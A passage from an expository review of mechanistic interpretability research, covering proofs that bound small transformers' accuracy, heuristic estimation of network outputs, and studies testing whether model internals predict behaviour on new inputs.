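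There are 4 × 49³ = 470,596 sequences in which the other three numbers are at most 48. The hardest case has 48 in all three places, because this takes the most attention away from 50 and puts it all on a single other number. Each 48 gets 1/3.44² ≈ 0.084 times as much attention as 50. So 50 gets 1/(1 + 3 × 0.084) ≈ 80% of the attention, and the 48s share the other 20%. The logit of 50 is then higher than the logit of 48 by 20 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 12, and by at least 8 after allowing for the rest of the network. This one calculation therefore proves that the network answers 50 on all 470,596 sequences.

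If we let the other numbers go up to 49, the group grows to 500,000 sequences and the hardest case becomes three 49s. The lead is then only 1.4, which the rest of the network could reverse, so the calculation proves nothing about the group. Only four sequences in the group are in doubt, one for each position of the 50. We could check those separately, but that would make the proof longer.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

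The actual proofs involve the same trade-off. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simplified versions of that sequence. These contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one of the others. For even shorter proofs, they grouped the simplified sequences and checked only the worst case in each group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

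| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check the simplified sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Check groups of simplified sequences | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bookkeeping | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of how the proof combines worst cases. When two parts of a logit depend on the same number and the proof finds the worst case for each part separately, it may assume that the number is 50 in one part and 12 in the other, which can't happen. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the second part over everything except the shared number and moving that average into the first part. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

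Proofs of the same length also tended to give better bounds for networks that fit the interpretation more closely.

The proof isn't strictly needed with four numbers, since the researchers could run every sequence. Doing that with 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. For networks trained on 20 numbers, the proof based on simplified sequences took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%, even though nearly all the sequences it covers will never be tested.

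### When small errors add up

An interpretation never matches a network exactly, and the shortest proofs had to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues consider this a key challenge for the whole approach. If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they will usually add up to about 0.3. In the worst case they add up to 10, which is enough to overturn most correct answers.

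In these networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. One pattern in the product, the size of the number being attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with this pattern leaves only a small error. Because calculating the product is slow, the researchers tried simplifying each matrix first. Each simplification was also accurate, but the worst-case error from combining them was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

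The errors don't line up this way, but a proof has to explain why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, because the errors have no structure to describe.

### Modular addition as the area under a curve

The same difficulty appears in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, where Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that add modulo 59 by the pizza method. The MLP layer in that method has to double an angle, and they found that its neurons do this by approximating an integral.

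Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency k and has its own phase φ, and its effect on the logits has almost exactly twice that phase. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their combined output would be

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right] \cos(w_k c + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where w_k is 2πk/59. The right side is the wave that the network needs for scoring the answer c. The real network has 512 neurons, each of which contributes a rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve.

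This lets us bound the error without trying any inputs. One part of ReLU is easy to handle separately. Without that part, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the curve can't move far from the top of a rectangle within that rectangle's width. Adding up the largest possible gaps gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c, and the calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons instead of the number of inputs.

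For the four main frequencies of one network, the error bound was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. Some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and others too few, so the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues knew this but had no quick way to calculate how much cancels, so their proof adds the errors together as if none cancelled, which makes the bound loose.

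The bound also covers only how well the neurons approximate the integral, so it doesn't prove that the network adds correctly. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps on pairs where the pizza method barely separates the right answer from the others. As a result, the full network's logits fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though the main computation is the pizza method.

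### Using bounds to compare explanations

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had disagreed about this task. For each proof, Wu and colleagues built an idealized network that follows an explanation exactly. They then calculated how far the right answer leads the runner-up in the idealized network, and how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

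In Wu and colleagues' combined explanation, the idealized network has the same lead for every pair of rearrangements, so one run gives the lead for all 14,400. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks they trained. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

Stander and colleagues' coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. The idealized networks favored the right answer, but the explanation was so incomplete that the real network could always differ from them by more than the right answer's lead. Chughtai and colleagues' matrix explanation didn't give a useful bound either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLU step multiplies matrices.

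The combined explanation also failed on about half the networks, where its bound was close to 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks worked differently from the explanation, and some lacked neurons it requires. The failed proofs had therefore correctly identified networks that the researchers didn't understand. Among the 55 networks with no such differences, the average bound was 91.7%.

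A good bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against one. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn each informal explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge they may have been too pessimistic about the coset account.

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck in applying them to larger models, and proposes deriving proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a tool that represents a network's activations as features shared across layers.

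### Estimates that give up the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, is pursuing an alternative without the guarantee. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a *heuristic estimator* as an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the quantity's value.

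One example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that √101's digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once the estimator has a proof for every digit, it gives the exact answer, 78.

The estimator treats the parts of a problem as independent unless an argument shows that they are related. For the 1,000 small errors above, it would give a typical total of about 0.3 instead of 10. However, the estimate can be wrong, and a new argument can change it, whereas a valid bound stays valid regardless of later discoveries.

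ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the target that an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. The advantage could be largest for rare events. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate this from a few million runs, while sampling the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

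ARC reported progress in 2025 on networks with random weights, and published the details in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The researchers estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution. They describe the activations in each layer by their *cumulants*, which include the mean, the variance and measures of how far a distribution departs from a normal one. Starting from the inputs, they approximate how each layer changes the cumulants, without running the network.

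For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare outputs. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. That many runs would almost never produce such an output.

The method becomes less accurate in deeper networks and relies on the weights being random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method keeps only the simplest departures from a normal distribution, but training can make some complicated ones important.

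ARC has had some success with trained networks, but only very small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One with just 10 weights receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to find the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. The researchers showed from its weights that it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁. When the two numbers are close, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹. The network therefore switches its answer slightly to one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and the share of inputs that fall in the gap is

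$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation also shows that the network's errors occur on pairs of nearly equal numbers. Few accounts of larger networks give both the error rate and the inputs that cause errors.

ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-weight network that finds the second-largest of three numbers. The next network it studied closely has 432 weights and does the same for ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers identified what several of its neurons compute, including one that keeps track of the largest number so far. But they couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy well, partly because they had no way to deal with the errors in their approximations. Gross and colleagues ran into the same obstacle, and no longer requiring a worst-case guarantee hasn't yet removed it.

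### What a bound says about other inputs

A bound applies only to the inputs named in it. For example, a proof that one of Kruthoff's networks adds three-digit numbers correctly would not cover six-digit sums, most of which those networks got wrong.

A guaranteed accuracy can also stop holding if some inputs become more common. Gross and colleagues' 95.3% assumes that all sequences of four numbers are equally likely. The other 4.7% are sequences on which the network was not proven correct, so they are counted as wrong. If someone used the network only on those, the proof would guarantee nothing. The network is still guaranteed to be right on the sequences the proof covers, however often they occur, so a list of them would be more useful than the percentage to anyone who expects the frequencies to change.

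For a language model, even defining the inputs a guarantee should cover is difficult. We can define every sum of two ten-digit numbers and its correct answer, but we have no such definition for every question a user might ask. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list a related problem as a key challenge: extending their estimates to inputs that researchers can collect examples of but can't describe with a formula.

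## Direct tests of whether internals predict behavior on unseen data

When nobody can list the inputs a network will face, a proof can't cover them, so the only way to find out whether an account of its mechanism predicts its behavior is to test it. Most of the successes described so far involve one network and a few inputs that the researchers chose, and it's hard to tell how many similar attempts failed and went unreported. Several groups have therefore started to measure how often such predictions succeed across many models or tasks.

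### Simplified models that stop matching the original

Researchers often simplify a network and then interpret the simplified version. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) simplified transformers trained on bracket languages and on code completion. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on new kinds of input. In some cases the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled, while in others it did better than the original.

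One common simplification, singular value decomposition, shows how this can happen. It keeps only the k directions along which a network's activations vary most:

$$h \approx V_k V_k^{T} h$$

Here h is an activation vector and the columns of V_k are the chosen directions. The discarded part is small on the data used to choose them, but it may be large on other data. Suppose one direction encodes whether a closing bracket is unmatched. If every bracket in the analysis data is matched, the activations hardly vary along that direction, so the simplification drops it. The simplified network will then fail to detect unmatched brackets even if the original detects them.

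GPT-2 small's name circuit had the opposite problem. Run in isolation, it did better than the full model on prompts that repeated both names.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this concern on 270 small transformers. Each learned to label strings of brackets true or false from training data that two different rules explain perfectly. Let o(j) and c(j) be the number of opening and closing brackets in the first j positions of a string of length n.

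- The *counting rule* answers true if o(n) = c(n).
- The *nesting rule* also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

The training data contained only strings that satisfy both rules or neither. The table adds a third, much cruder rule based only on the first bracket.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule | In the training data? |
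|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | true | this kind, yes |
| `()))` | false | false | true | this kind, yes |
| `())(` | true | false | true | never |
| `))((` | true | false | false | never |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, weight decay and random seeds. All of them correctly classified at least 99% of held-out strings of the kinds seen in training. On 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, 66 networks answered true every time, consistent with the counting rule. Another 28 answered false at least 90% of the time, consistent with the nesting rule, but only three of these did so every time.

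Another 18 networks followed the first-bracket rule on the new strings. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that these networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, and weight decay tends to remove unused mechanisms. If this is right, a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar data can determine a network's behavior when the data change.

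### Predicting the rule from attention

The researchers tried to predict each network's rule from how its attention heads behaved on familiar strings alone. A position is a *violation* if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, like the third position of `())(`. A head tracks violations in a string if its attention from the end of the string separates them from all the other positions, by being either higher or lower on the violations. A *hierarchical head* tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

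No first-layer head met this definition, which makes sense if an earlier layer has to find the violations. One-layer networks also never learned the nesting rule.

Networks with a hierarchical head were expected to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did, by the loose standard of rejecting more than half of the new strings. But the test detected such a head in only 68% of the networks that followed the rule. The others may check nesting without producing this attention pattern, since earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can do so with uniform attention.

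Li and colleagues also compared ways of making the prediction for networks they had set aside. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random network that follows the nesting rule above a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. (The usual name for this score is AUROC.)

| Information used | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
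| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When results were already available for networks with the same settings, the settings alone predicted behavior better than the internals did. The internals were useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, since the settings alone then did little better than guessing.

The statistics in the second row include how far along the string a head's attention is centered and how much goes to the last tenth. They don't use nesting, yet they predicted the rule about as well as the heads that the researchers had interpreted. The experiment is good evidence that attention on familiar data can help predict behavior on new data, but weaker evidence that a person has to interpret the attention first.

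### Predictive heads that oppose the rule

Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to violations. *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations if the last position is a violation, and to non-violations otherwise. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

Every new string ends with equal counts, so its last position is never a violation. Sign-matching heads should therefore attend to positions that aren't violations. But 25% of them switched to consistently favoring violations, so a correct description of how those heads behaved on familiar strings would have been wrong on new ones.

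Li and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the behavior they predicted by replacing all attention in each network with uniform attention. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but networks with sign-matching heads became better. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result. Both types of head correlate with the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads seem to work against it.

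That result depends on sorting the heads by their behavior on the new strings. When the researchers sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings, which is all the predictions use, ablation tended to make both types of network worse at following the nesting rule. The heads that switch roles probably account for some of the difference. So the evidence that a predictive head can oppose its rule is less direct than it first appears.

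Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on new strings, and the two effects correlated at just 0.24. Anyone who ablated attention only on familiar strings, as is standard practice, would have concluded that it hardly matters. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

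### Turning statements into questions

The same researchers tried the approach on 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. These models turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because in the training data the first auxiliary is always the main clause's.

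Two rules for turning a statement into a question give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Some models learned one rule and some the other, even though they shared one design and differed only in their random seeds.

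Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of the models that did so had such a head. The ranking score was 0.76.

The presence of such a head predicted which rule a model followed only slightly better than guessing the same rule for every model. Since 59 of the 79 models had the head, the percentages imply that about 53 models followed the main-clause rule. Guessing that rule every time would have been right for 67% of the models, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the head.

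It's also less clear here why the prediction should work. On familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so attending to it is just as useful for a model that follows the simpler rule. Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so the heads don't seem to carry out the rule either.

### Checking whether a model computed the right variable

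Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about causal analysis in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and predicted whether each of its answers would be correct after changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter.

Their five tasks were choosing the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they started from an existing account of an intermediate variable that the model computes. In the name task, for instance, the variable is whether the answer is the first or second name.

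They located each variable by searching for a small set of directions in the residual stream, the rows of a matrix Q. If r_base and r_src are the activations from two prompts, then

$$r' = (I - Q^{T}Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^{T}Q\, r_{\text{src}}$$

keeps everything from the first prompt except the part along those directions, which comes from the second. The researchers trained Q so that the model's output after this swap would be the one that the variable's new value implies.

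This led to two ways of predicting whether an answer is right:

- *Counterfactual simulation* takes the variable from the new prompt and inserts it into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the patched model keeps giving the answers the variable implies, the model probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt too.
- *Value probing* trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value. If the reading is ambiguous, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

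Huang and colleagues compared these with the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its answer) and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows scores on six of the ten changes they tested, where guessing would again score 0.5. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
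|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices: another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Countries: one-sided examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions: a distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Value probing was much less reliable, although it uses the same variables.

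The ordinary probe's results show why testing on familiar data isn't enough. The probe scored at least 0.80 on all five tasks before the prompts changed, but its score fell to 0.61 with Chinese names and to 0.44, worse than guessing, when the researchers reworded the name task as a story with a question.

The country task gives the clearest comparison between simulation and confidence. Each prompt started with two example cities from the same country, which made the model more likely to give that country again. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and predictions from confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. Predictions were more useful with examples from Suriname, where the model was right only 72% of the time. Confidence fell to 0.74 there, but simulation stayed at 0.93.

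Counterfactual simulation needs the activations from the new prompt, so someone has to run the model on that prompt and then several more times with the patched prompts. These scores therefore don't mean that anyone can list the model's errors in advance. The probes that detect errors in three-digit sums have the same limit.

Predicting behavior from internals also depends on knowing the mechanism. Exam questions on law and algebra share little besides their multiple-choice format, and on familiar exam questions confidence did slightly better than simulation (0.81 against 0.79). Some representations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, so causal importance isn't enough either. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

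### Does prediction need a causal mechanism?

Li and colleagues argue that predicting a network's behavior from its internals doesn't require knowing how those internals cause the behavior. They compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to the effects of painkillers without tracing how one leads to the other. They say an attention pattern can reflect the rule a network follows even if the network doesn't use that pattern to apply the rule. They acknowledge that causal analysis can also produce good predictions, and cite the inserted "@@" that disrupted Claude's line breaks.

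Huang and colleagues expect that only the features a model uses will remain reliable when the inputs change. A feature the model doesn't use may accompany correct answers on familiar prompts but not on new ones.

Much of this disagreement arises because the studies predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole network has learned, using a correlation across many networks trained in similar ways. The same training can produce both the rule and the attention pattern, so the pattern can help predict the rule without causing the network's behavior. But this method needs a population of similar networks, and its score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 for training settings outside that population. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a leading language model. With a single model, a researcher has to know why a feature goes with correct answers to judge whether it still will on a new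 prompt.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend the causal side more generally. They sort claims using three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed: what tends to occur together, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. In their pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. That figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

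For predicting behavior on new inputs, the most relevant part of their argument is *transportability*, a theory by Pearl and Elias Bareinboim of when a causal effect measured in one setting also holds in another. In a simple case, two settings differ only in how often some condition z occurs. The effect of setting a component to the value x is then

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

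where the star marks the new setting and do(x) means that a researcher set the value by hand. The formula reweights effects already measured under each condition by how common that condition is in the new setting.

For GPT-2 small's name circuit, z could be the number of times the recipient's name appears. The name always appeared once in the ordinary prompts, and nobody had measured the effects for two appearances. The formula therefore has no effects to reweight for that case, and no amount of patching on the ordinary prompts would provide them. The condition also has to include everything relevant that changes between the settings, which is hard to guarantee for a language model.

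Joshi and colleagues argue that unexamined assumptions of this kind explain why edits to a model's knowledge often fail on reworded prompts. They leave open whether the theory can identify those prompts before anyone makes the edit. They therefore argue for the approach but don't yet show that it predicts better.

They also reply to researchers who would judge interpretability only by whether it helps on practical test tasks. They argue that success on one task is little evidence about other tasks unless it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on others. This is a fair point, but it also applies to causal experiments such as Li and colleagues' ablations, whose effects on familiar strings were little evidence of their effects on new ones.

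### Using the same circuit across a task

If a model solves every version of a task with the same circuit, its success on some versions is a reason to expect success on others. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a way to measure this without working out what the circuit computes. For each connection e between components, Sun measures how much the model's error L rises when that connection is ablated:

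$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

Here M is the model and M_{e} is the model without connection e. Two versions of a task use similar circuits if c(e) ranks the connections in a similar order for both. *Circuit stability* is the average correlation between these rankings across versions of the task.

Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2b on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. The rankings fell into about five groups. Sums with a much longer first number used a different group of connections from sums with a much longer second number. This suggested that the model processes a + b and b + a differently, so Sun expected its accuracy to depend on the order of the numbers.

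As predicted, Gemma's accuracy depended on the order of the numbers when it added a two-digit number and a six-digit number. It got 70% of these sums right when the six-digit number came first and 47% when the two-digit number did. Pairs whose lengths differ by one digit belong to the same group in either order, and Gemma's accuracy on them was mostly similar in both orders, such as 22% and 28% for six- and seven-digit numbers. But it scored 44% and 60% for five- and six-digit numbers, so belonging to the same group doesn't guarantee similar accuracy.

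The measure suggests that two kinds of sum may differ in accuracy, but not which will be harder or by how much. Poor accuracy could also cause some of the link by changing the rankings, because removing a connection may do little further harm where a model already fails.

A difference between circuits can point to either failure or success, so interpreting the measure also requires knowing the task's rules. In logical expressions that contain only "not", adding parentheses never changes the answer, but the model phi-1.5 used different connections for expressions with parentheses, and its performance dropped by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should process them differently. Phi-1.5 did, and its accuracy hardly changed.

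### A public competition

Researchers ran all these tests on data they had prepared themselves. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition that uses difficult math olympiad problems and a hidden test set. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an existing contest for AI systems.

Each test item consists of a problem, a model that answers it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. The task is to decide whether the model will still answer correctly after the change. If the model fails on most of the changed versions, the organizers label it not robust. They leave out unclear cases.

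Mathematicians generate the changed versions by writing a short program for each problem that captures the reasoning behind its solution. The changes include new names, typos, irrelevant information and missing premises that make the problem unsolvable. In early trials, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one geometry problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and typos reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another problem from 60% to 30%. The plan was to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing, with at least eight models, giving about 240 test items.

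The organizers tried two baselines on one 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's activations reached 58% accuracy, with a reported spread of about 8 percentage points, so it may not be much better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons reached 69%, with a spread of about 10 points. Neither baseline uses an explanation of how the model solves the problem.

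The rules also allow entrants to use output probabilities and other statistics that require no interpretation. A winning entry could therefore show that robustness is predictable without showing that knowledge of a mechanism helped. To find out whether it helped, the organizers would have to compare the best entries that use internal mechanisms with the best that don't.

According to the AIMO Interpretability Challenge website, submissions closed on October 25, 2026, and a workshop will follow on December 11. The organizers don't appear to have published results as of early December.
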